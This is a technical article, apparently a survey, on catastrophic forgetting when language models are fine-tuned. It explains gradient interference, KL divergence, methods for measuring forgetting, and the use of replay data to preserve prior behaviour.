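# Preserving a language model's earlier behaviour during further fine-tuning

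## What further training changes in a model, and why it forgets

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already works, usually on a small and narrow set of examples, to teach it something new, such as a programming language, a medical specialty, or a different manner of answering. The model generally learns the new skill but gets worse at some of the old ones. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, for example, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical questions, and it got worse at mathematics. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe, and have looked for ways to limit it since around 1990.

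The *original model* is the model just before the further training, and the *new task* is whatever that training should teach. *Prior behaviour* is everything the original model does that should be preserved, including its abilities, instruction following, refusals, style and length of reasoning. *Forgetting* is a measured loss of prior behaviour after training on the new task. Some authors define forgetting more broadly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which includes rewording an answer that is still correct.

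### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in it. A model with weights θ (the numbers that training adjusts) therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible texts, written p_θ. The original model has weights θ* and distribution p_θ*.

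Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights to lower the *next-token loss* on an enormous body of text. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens. If the model gave a token probability 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gave the token probability 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats.

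*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps this loss and changes the data. The trainer supplies prompts with answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that trainers usually mask the prompts so that only the answer tokens count towards the loss. In Lambert's example of how SFT changes the distribution, a model fresh from pretraining may respond to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it continues the pattern. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris.

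In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model samples its own answers, a reward function or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. These data are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the current version of the model and change as it changes. An SFT dataset stays fixed, and its answers come from people or other models, so it can contain text that the model in training would almost never produce. RL can only reweight answers that the model already gives at least occasionally.

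### Why a step on one prompt moves the others

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the optimiser computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the probability of the new answer fastest, and moves the weights a little way along it. Let g_new be that gradient, g_old the corresponding gradient for some old answer to some old prompt, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, one plain gradient step on the new example has this effect on the old one:

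change in log p(old answer) ≈ η × (g_old · g_new)

The old answer becomes more probable if the dot product is positive and less probable if it is negative. The dot product is zero only when the two gradients are at right angles. In a model with billions of weights, many pairs of gradients will be nearly at right angles, so a single step does little harm to most answers. But every prompt runs through the same weights, and a fine-tuning run may take thousands of steps, so small changes can add up.

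Ren (2025), in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks the effect of training on a new example on the model's prediction for an old input into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction for the new example and the correct answer, so a more surprising answer causes a larger change. The second is how similar the two inputs are, measured by the network's gradients. The third is a normalisation that depends on the model's current prediction for the old input. Ren illustrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the network also gave more probability to the label "4" when given a 9, because the two digits are similar by this measure. Its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend this kind of analysis to language models.

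The SFT loss is an average over new-task answers, so it does not penalise a model for forgetting other abilities. Two sets of weights that do equally well on those answers get the same score, even if one can no longer handle French. The damage can also extend beyond the subject of the new data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code and found that the models also gave toxic replies to general prompts. Neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing had this effect, so training on code cannot by itself explain it.

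The one-step formula is a poor guide to a whole run, though. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. In models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they measured how far the correct answer led the strongest wrong one for 64 facts at a time. They fitted a linear model to the changes in these leads under small nudges to the trainable parameters, and it predicted the effects of other small nudges with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998. But five forecasts of forgetting that they built on it all failed. In the smallest language model, losing a single fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the linear model. They could still use the measurements to certify a fact as unlikely to be lost if its sensitivity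 to the training changed little during the run compared with the size of its lead.

Adam and other common optimisers use momentum, so each update includes gradients from earlier steps as well as the current one. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) separates the effects of the current and earlier gradients in three families of language models. Over training, the current gradient tended to preserve the old answers, while the accumulated gradients, mainly the older ones from the new task, worked against them. Resetting the momentum could either reduce or increase forgetting immediately, but over longer runs with Adam it led to a lower loss on the old task.

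### Suppressed or erased

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain what it needs to give it. In the momentum experiments, the old answers as a group lost probability, yet the models usually became better at distinguishing the right old answer from the other old ones. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The experimenters deleted some of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on sentences generated from the remaining rules, so the new data omitted some constructions but added none. The models soon stopped producing the missing constructions, while the internal representations behind them decayed only after much longer fine-tuning. Models trained on an artificial grammar are very different from chat assistants, but if large models behave the same way, much early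 forgetting should be easy to reverse.

Shared weights explain how damage can spread without settling where it will land. For the case of a model that loses old facts while learning new ones, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares three accounts:

- SFT rewards the model for producing an answer every time, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows. The damage should then be much the same whatever the new facts look like.
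- New facts compete with old ones for limited room. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of facts.
- New and old facts have overlapping internal representations. The damage should then fall mostly on entities similar in meaning to the new ones.

Based on synthetic experiments that varied overlap and scale separately, the paper identifies semantic overlap as the cause of forgetting. This agrees with the similarity factor in Ren's analysis, although the explanations are not mutually exclusive. The experiments concern facts, so it remains open whether the finding applies to style and refusals.

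### Measuring the distance between two models

Keeping a model near its original behaviour requires a measure of how far it has moved. Researchers usually use the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), and some also use it to predict forgetting. It is the average, over possible outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The result depends on which model's outputs are used for the average. *Forward KL* uses the original model's outputs, while *reverse KL* uses those of the model in training.

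Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, to which the original model gives probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and fine-tuning turns these into 0.9 and 0.1. Then:

forward KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats

reverse KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116 nats

The difference is small here, but it grows if training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, where forward KL is 0.778 and reverse KL is 0.309. As the second answer's probability approaches zero, forward KL increases without limit, while reverse KL levels off at 0.357. Forward KL therefore penalizes a model more heavily for dropping something the original did, while reverse KL heavily penalizes a model that often produces what the original almost never would.

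Nobody can add up this sum over all possible texts, but one can estimate it from samples. For forward KL, with texts x drawn from the original model, the sum splits into two averages:

KL(p_θ* ‖ p_θ) = average of log p_θ*(x) − average of log p_θ(x)

Only the second average depends on the weights being trained. Lowering the forward KL from the original model is therefore equivalent, on average, to lowering the ordinary next-token loss on text the original model wrote.

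### The loss that most methods share

Most methods for limiting forgetting fill in one template:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × preservation loss

The number λ sets the weight of the preservation loss relative to the new-task loss. When λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. As λ grows, the model stays closer to what it was and may learn less. Whether both losses can be low at once depends partly on the model's spare capacity.

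The methods differ in what they use as the second term. Bansal and Sanghavi use forward KL from the original model, estimated as above. Marek and colleagues use either next-token loss or KL on *replay* data, which are texts that represent the model's earlier behaviour and are included in training alongside the new examples. Another option is to penalise the squared distance between the new and old weights, ‖θ − θ*‖², rather than a change in outputs. RL from human feedback has the same structure with the signs reversed. In Lambert's formulation, training maximises the reward minus β times a KL penalty, with β in place of λ. That penalty is usually reverse KL, because the samples come from the model being trained. Other methods add no second term and instead alter the first by changing which answers the model trains on.

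A penalty on outputs directly constrains a model only on the texts used to compute it. The natural choice is the original model's training data, but these are usually unavailable because developers often publish a model's weights without its training data or recipe. Bansal and Sanghavi call this the data-oblivious setting. They used the small model OLMo-1B for part of their work because its pretraining data are public, which let them compare their method with replaying those data. Marek and colleagues worked with a Llama 3.2 model, whose training data are not public, so they substituted the corpus of a different model.

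### From addition tables to learning without forgetting

The problem is older than language models. French (1999), in the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits its discovery to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990). McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the seventeen sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff all attributed the network's forgetting to its single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

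The early score was all or nothing, which could be misleading. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that a network that appeared to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly. Later work found cases of more severe loss. The basic result has held up. When Marek and colleagues taught a two-million-parameter transformer to add, reverse, sort and then add modulo 1000, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next.

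An obvious remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples in with the new. In 1995 Anthony Robins showed how to do this without the old examples. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its responses, and used these pairs in place of the old examples while the network learned the new ones. Although the inputs are meaningless, the responses carry information about the function the network has learned.

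Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, applied a related idea to image classifiers, using real images from the new task as inputs. Before training, they ran each image through the original network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old labels. They then trained on the new labels while penalising departures from the recorded probabilities, usually with a weight λ of 1. This method did far better than plain fine-tuning on the old tasks and usually slightly better on the new ones. How they measured departures made little difference.

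The method's weakness is its choice of inputs, since photographs for a new task may cover the old task's subject matter badly. Li and Hoiem acknowledged this and treated joint training on the old and new data as the upper limit for their method. Another group independently developed almost the same technique, saw much larger losses, and concluded that the old data has to be kept. Li and Hoiem attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks, because they had started from a network trained on a large dataset and added small tasks, whereas the other group had started small and added large ones.

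## Deciding what to keep and measuring whether it was kept

Nobody can check all of a model's prior behaviour, so the trainer has to pick a sample of it to compare before and after fine-tuning. It is best to pick the sample before training, because a trainer who has already seen the results may favour the tests that came out well. The trainer can still score the original model later if someone kept the weights.

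### Choosing the tests

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of three groups of behaviour. The first covers what the model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and coping with rephrased questions or other languages. The second covers what it does by default, including whether it answers or refuses, how long its answers are, and how much it hedges. The third covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool calls, long conversations and citations. *CapTrack* tests these behaviours with 28 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 19,300 items, and reports each score as a percentage change from the original model's score.

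A broad set of tests can catch forgetting that popular benchmarks miss. After an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its scores rose on two popular benchmarks, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions. But its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. Its verbosity score also fell by 4.3%, which some law firms might welcome, so the list of tests should state which changes count as harm.

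If there is only time for a few tests, the skills a model gained late in its training are good ones to test first. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four chat models on news-style or biomedical documents. On the news documents, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 80.7 to 65.8 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and from 49.9 to 24.5 on hard mathematics, but only from 53.7 to 52.3 on a general reasoning suite. Instruction following, mathematics and code were also the skills that had improved most in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Across seven tests, the correlation between a skill's improvement in post-training and its later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and 0.56 for the fourth. If the developer has also published the pretrained model,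 comparing it with the assistant shows which skills are most at risk.

The tests should also differ from the new task, because learning the new task can raise scores on similar tests and hide losses. They should differ from any old data used for protection too, because a good score on a replayed task is weak evidence about everything else. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, kept four test tasks out of their replay data. When they taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify stances, its average accuracy on these held-out tasks fell by 4.34 points without replay and by 3.99 points with replay of one old task, but rose by 0.86 points with replay of four old tasks.

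For each test, the trainer should save the original model's answer to every item, along with the prompt template and sampling settings, because some of the comparisons below can't be made from an average score alone.

### Gain and drop

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, summarise a training run with two numbers. If A is the fraction of correct answers, then:

gain = A(trained model, new task) − A(original model, new task)

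drop = average over the other tasks of [A(original model, task) − A(trained model, task)]

A positive drop means forgetting, and a negative one means that the model improved on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues trained models on one task at a time: IFEval, the knowledge test MMLU, or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They measured the drop on the remaining tasks, a mathematics test and two safety sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on a larger model's answers compares with RL as follows, in percentage points:

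| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

RL was clearly better on MMLU and Countdown, where it learned more and forgot less. On IFEval, SFT learned more but also forgot more, so these two runs aren't enough to rank the methods. SFT might have forgotten as little as RL if it had stopped at a gain of 18.4. Any method can avoid forgetting by barely training the model, so a drop in earlier performance is hard to interpret without the accompanying gain.

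### Comparing methods at equal gain

Researchers can compare methods by training with each one many times under different settings and plotting old-task performance against new-task performance. For each method, the runs that no other run beats on both measures form the *Pareto frontier*, the best trade-offs the method achieved. One method beats another if its frontier shows higher old-task performance at the same new-task performance.

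In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL this way on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They varied the learning rate, batch size, schedule and number of passes over the data. As new-task accuracy rose, RL's scores on old tasks stayed nearly level while SFT's fell, most sharply in mathematics. The published curves are exponential fits to the runs within two accuracy points of each frontier, so they show each method at its best rather than in a typical run.

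A less demanding alternative is to set a limit on forgetting and compare new-task gains within that limit. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried ten learning rates and kept the run with the best new-task score among those that lost no more than about five points on each of IFEval, mathematics and code. Under this rule, plain fine-tuning of Qwen-2.5-7B on the news documents lost 4.0 points on IFEval, compared with 14.9 in the earlier run, and 4.6 on mathematics, compared with 25.4, while keeping about four-fifths of the new-task gain. A new method compared only with the earlier run would have got credit for an improvement that a different learning rate also delivers.

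Choosing the best of many runs is risky because some will look good by luck. Cho and colleagues reduced this risk in their main comparisons by fixing the learning rate during a separate tuning phase and then averaging over five training seeds.

### A gauge that needs no old data

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting without any old-task tests. Their best candidate was the forward KL from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task:

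gauge = average over new-task prompts x of KL(p_θ*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

As before, samples from the original model are enough to estimate it. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why answers to chemistry questions should indicate anything about a model's coding, so the evidence is experimental.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy task. A small network was trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned on the digits alone and tested for what it had forgotten about clothing. The digit task was to tell even from odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could reach full accuracy in many different ways. Each training method was run about 500 times. A single quadratic curve relating forward KL to forgetting fitted the different methods with an R² of 0.96, meaning it accounted for 96% of the variation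 in forgetting. Three measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. Reverse KL reached 0.93, so the direction of the KL made little difference here.

A correlation like this could arise because longer training increases both KL and forgetting. But SFT caused less forgetting than RL when its labels were calculated to make the network fully accurate while moving it as little as possible in KL. This is good evidence that, in this task, the choice of target matters and not just the amount of training.

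In language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Their figures for weight changes come only from the toy task, so they do not show that KL is the better predictor in language models.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and drop was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. RL had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task that they tabulate, which is consistent with its training on answers the model already gives. But of the two kinds of SFT they tried, the one with the higher KL had the smaller drop in four of the six combinations. KL predicts the drop even less well across tasks. A small Llama model trained by RL on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and forgot nothing,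 while a small Qwen model trained by SFT on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. This may be partly because KL summed over a whole answer grows with the answer's length.

Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL per token on their training documents and compared it with losses on IFEval and mathematics. On the news documents, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the eight comes close, so these results neither support nor refute a relation between KL and the losses.

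KL divergence seems useful for spotting large differences between runs on the same new task, and it takes little enough compute to track during training. But a KL value that is safe for one task may not be safe for another, and the abilities on the list still need to be tested even when the value is low.

### What averages hide

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical questions and compared its answers before and after training on each item of four held-out tasks. 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. They therefore also report *retention*, the share of the original model's correct answers that are still correct after training. In one of their runs with a smaller model, average held-out accuracy fell by only 2 points,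 but retention was 89.6%. Averaging over tasks also hides larger losses on individual tasks. In the same setting, accuracy on the worst-hit task fell by 9.6 points.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting items because one fact cannot stand in for another. Remembering a new president does not make up for forgetting an old one. They also point out that some losses on multiple-choice tests are only lucky guesses that ran out. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, its share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the share of wrong answers after training to estimate how many losses are due to chance:

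chance losses = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

With four options and 70% accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, the correction is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3% of items. If 8% of items went from right to wrong, the corrected figure is 5%.

This correction is probably too small when the model doesn't know the same items before and after training. In the example, the model guesses on 40% of the items. If it guesses again on those items after training, it will go from right to wrong on 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 7.5%, of all items, even though its knowledge has not changed. Real models do not guess evenly, so neither figure is exact. A more direct check is to run the original model twice with different sampling seeds and count how many answers change.

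Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 pairs of models before and after training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, milder than much of the earlier literature suggests, and the larger losses were often in culture and general knowledge. Mathematics often improved at the same time, so an overall average can rise even when knowledge is lost. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern. After SFT or RL had improved overall performance, models got wrong 6.1% to 16% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

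### Lost or suppressed

Some wrong answers come from a change of format rather than a loss of ability. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for code might answer a question about a president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Others gave a number where the test expected a letter. Reading a sample of the wrong answers is the quickest way to find these format changes.

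The model may also be treating the prompt as the wrong task. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that a language model infers from the prompt which of its many behaviours to use, and that fine-tuning biases this inference. A carefully selected prompt can then bring the old ability back. Ordinary users will not know that prompt, so the missing ability should still count towards the drop. But the remedy is different, because the model does not need to relearn the ability.

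Another useful test is to put the missing information back in the prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on twenty facts in turn, then asked the questions again with the relevant fact in the prompt. A model that succeeds only with this help can still use the fact but cannot recall it. After training on repeated statements, 68.8% of the wrong answers about thoroughly forgotten facts contained material from a later fact, which suggests interference but does not show that the earlier fact survived. Training on varied examples also lowered the average score on an unrelated benchmark from 81.0% to 62.3%, so the damage was not limited to the facts.

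Brief retraining gives stronger evidence, as long as it cannot teach the answers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the model still had the facts, they retrained it on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half. It scored about 96%, even when the retraining came after all the fine-tuning on new people. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the model must have kept them.

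The result also depends on when the model is tested. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, used similar biographies and fine-tuned only on new facts whose answers resembled those of one group of old facts. Recall of the other old group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. They argue that early training shifts the internal representations of all facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. This makes the old facts hard to recall but leaves their positions relative to one another mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift shrinks and the old facts become easier to recall. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause lasting loss. When they subtracted the common shift in a transformer trained on these biographies, the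 collapse disappeared. Testing during the collapse would overstate the permanent damage, and testing during the recovery would miss the later decline, so it is worth scoring several checkpoints and not just the last.

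## Mixing old data into the new training

Replay mixes text like the model's earlier training data into the training for the new task. The trainer has to decide where this text comes from, how much of each batch it fills, which loss to apply to it, and how heavily to weight that loss.

OpenAI used replay to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to limit losses on other tasks, and also trained a variant without that text. Human raters preferred both versions to GPT-3, so the improvement in following instructions did not depend on the pretraining text.

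### Share and weight

The simplest procedure draws each training text from the old data with probability p and from the new data otherwise. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the resulting loss as:

average loss = (1 − p) × new-task loss + p × loss on old text

Dividing by 1 − p gives the template common to most methods, with λ = p/(1 − p). A 1% share of old data gives a λ of about 0.01, a 10% share gives about 0.11, and an even split gives 1.

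The alternative is to process a separate replay batch at every step and multiply its loss by λ. Marek and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, by default with a replay batch a quarter the size of the new-task batch. In one experiment they set λ to 10. To give old text the same weight in a mixed batch, it would have to make up 91% of the batch. A separate batch takes much less compute, but multiplying the gradient from a few texts by ten also multiplies its noise.

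Published replay rates are easy to misread. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, use ρ for the fraction of training steps spent on old data. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use it for the number of replay texts per new example, so their ρ = 1 is an even split. Text length also affects how much weight the old data gets, because SFT usually computes the loss only on answer tokens, while replayed documents contribute every token. If the loss is averaged over all these tokens, a batch with equal numbers of 100-token answers and 900-token documents gives the documents 90% of the weight.

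Replay also lengthens training. If a share p of the training examples is old data, the run needs 1/(1 − p) times as many steps to cover the new data as many times as it would without replay. That is 11% more steps at a 10% share and twice as many at 50%.

### How much old data is enough

Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, from legal opinions to emails. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining data from 0 to 5%, which made 1,500 runs. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out new text and measured its loss on held-out pretraining text. This formula predicted the result with an average error of about half a percent:

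loss on old text after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with model size, and replay has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bp.

Their rule of thumb is that a 1% share of old data is enough, but the benefit depends heavily on the new data. For mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the pretraining text, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay divides the middle term by about 28. For Wikipedia articles, B is 287 and α is 0.53, so the same share only halves the term. Replay does not reduce the constant E, which is about 0.05 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the constant learning rate they used in fine-tuning, which undoes part of the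 benefit of pretraining's final low-rate phase.

A 1% share can be very little text. In one of the runs, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by its best checkpoint. The pool of pretraining text still has to be large enough for the length of the run. When Bethune and colleagues restricted it to as few as 32,000 tokens, short runs were unharmed, but longer runs repeated the same passages so often that the model overfitted to them and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

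These results cover only loss on raw text in small models, and 1% old data is too little for much longer training. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text for about 12 billion tokens. Even when 10% of the training mix came from the model's own pretraining data, its loss on general text rose by 0.125 and its scores on general tasks fell by 6.7 points.

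Thede and colleagues propose varying the share of old data during training. Before each step, they score twice as many texts as the batch can hold. An old text's score is the current model's loss on it minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new text's score is the current model's loss minus that of a specialist model already trained on the new data, which measures how much the model has left to learn. The highest-scoring texts fill the batch. The share of old texts started at zero, because the model had not yet forgotten anything, and reached 19% to 32% by the end of their runs.

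On legal text, a model trained with this method learned as much as one trained with 10% fixed replay, with a smaller rise in general loss (0.071) and a smaller drop on general tasks (4.9 points). The method also beat randomly selected replay with the same average share of old data, so the improvement did not come merely from using more old data. But the specialist takes a complete extra training run, and Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once. If training a specialist isn't feasible, trying two or three fixed shares is simpler.

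### When replay helps the new task

Kotha and Liang found that replaying old text during fine-tuning helped models learn the new task when new data were scarce. They pretrained models of 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code, repeated many times. Adding web text to the fine-tuning stage lowered the loss on held-out new-task data. To reach the same loss without replay, the model would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics, or 1.09 times as much code. They shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps constant, so more computation can't explain the improvement.

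They then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using public datasets in place of Meta's unreleased training data. Replaying general instruction data improved accuracy at web navigation by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%, and helped more than replaying demonstrations from a different web navigation dataset. For a model learning Basque from 200 million tokens, replaying general web text improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. Both gains are the best from several proportions of replayed data, so a trainer who picks one proportion in advance may gain less.

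Kotha and Liang suggest that replay may soften the jump in loss during the first steps of fine-tuning or allow more time to recover from it. They also suggest that replay may stop the model from fitting the noise in a small dataset, as it did in a linear regression they built to illustrate the idea. Weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting, helped much less in their language models. The benefit of replay also depended on how unfamiliar the new data were. When they moved three-quarters of the code data into pretraining, replay no longer lowered the loss on code and sometimes raised it.

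### Real pretraining data can disappoint

Text sampled from the model itself can be better replay material than the original training data. Bansal and Sanghavi tested both by fine-tuning OLMo-1B, whose pretraining data are public, on mathematics questions. The original model averaged 29.5 on general tests. Fine-tuning without replay lowered that score to 23.6 and gave 29.5% accuracy on the new mathematics task. With one pretraining text for each new example, the general score was 24.7 and mathematics accuracy was 15.1%. With text sampled from the model instead, the best mix scored 28.2 on the general tests and 29.3% on mathematics.

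Most of the gap in general scores comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where real text scored 10.7 and self-generated text scored 23.2. On commonsense questions, the two scored almost the same, at 46.7 and 47.0. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that real pretraining text is too noisy and varied to work well in such small amounts. The comparison somewhat favours self-generated text, because they picked the best of several mixing ratios for it. At the one-to-one ratio used for the real data, self-generated text still scored clearly better, at 27.4 and 26.0%.

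The benefit levelled off quickly as the proportion of self-generated text increased. Adding self-generated text equal to 10% of the new examples raised the general average to 27.6 and lowered the mathematics score by about one point. At 200%, the general average was nearly the same, at 27.8, but the mathematics score had fallen to 22.5%. Bansal and Sanghavi kept the number of training steps fixed, so more replay meant fewer passes over the new data.

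### Two losses on the same text

All the results so far come from training on the old text with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, so the target at each position is the token that actually comes next. The other common choice is forward KL from the original model. The trainer uses the old text only as context, runs a frozen copy of the original model over it, and penalises the model in training for departing from the copy's probabilities for every possible next token.

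To see the difference between the two losses, suppose that after some passage the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, and that fine-tuning has not yet changed these probabilities. The model computes them from a score for each token. Under either loss, a training step changes each token's score in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability.

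Suppose the original model gives "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the replayed text continues with "dog". Next-token loss has a target of 1 for "dog" and 0 for the others, so at the start of fine-tuning the pushes on "cat", "dog" and "fox" are −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. With KL, the target is the original model's own probabilities, which the model still matches at that point, so all three pushes are zero.

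Now suppose the original model wrote the text, sampling from its full distribution. "Cat" will follow this passage 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. Averaged over many samples, the next-token gradients also come to zero. The two losses still have the same expected gradient once fine-tuning moves the model away from the original, as the formula for estimating forward KL implies. But next-token loss estimates that gradient by averaging over many sampled tokens, while KL computes the average over possible next tokens directly at each position. The extra noise in next-token loss can matter when replay batches are small.

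When the replayed text comes from another source, the two losses train the model toward different probabilities. If "dog" follows this passage 70% of the time in the replayed corpus, "cat" 20% and "fox" 10%, the average next-token pushes are +0.4 on "dog", −0.4 on "cat" and zero on "fox". With enough training, the model would learn the corpus's probabilities in place of its own. The KL pushes stay at zero until training on the new task changes the model's probabilities, and then they push those probabilities back toward their original values.

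Thede and colleagues express this in terms of weights. Let Δ be the change from the original weights, g the average gradient of the next-token loss on the replay text at those weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives. For small changes:

rise in replay loss ≈ g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

The gradient g of the replay loss at the original weights is close to zero on the model's own pretraining data, because pretraining has already lowered that loss about as far as it can. Moving away from those weights then tends to raise the loss. On substitute text, g is not zero, so the model can lower the replay loss by learning that text, even while it loses other abilities. KL from the original model has no first-order term at the original weights, because it is lowest there on any text.

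This may explain a result from Thede and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on German and replayed Nemotron's pretraining data as a substitute for Qwen's. Their adaptive replay kept the loss on the substitute text low, but accuracy on reasoning and mathematics still fell by about 6 points, compared with 10 without replay. Fixed replay of the same data preserved more. A low loss on the substitute text was therefore not a reliable sign that the model had kept its abilities.

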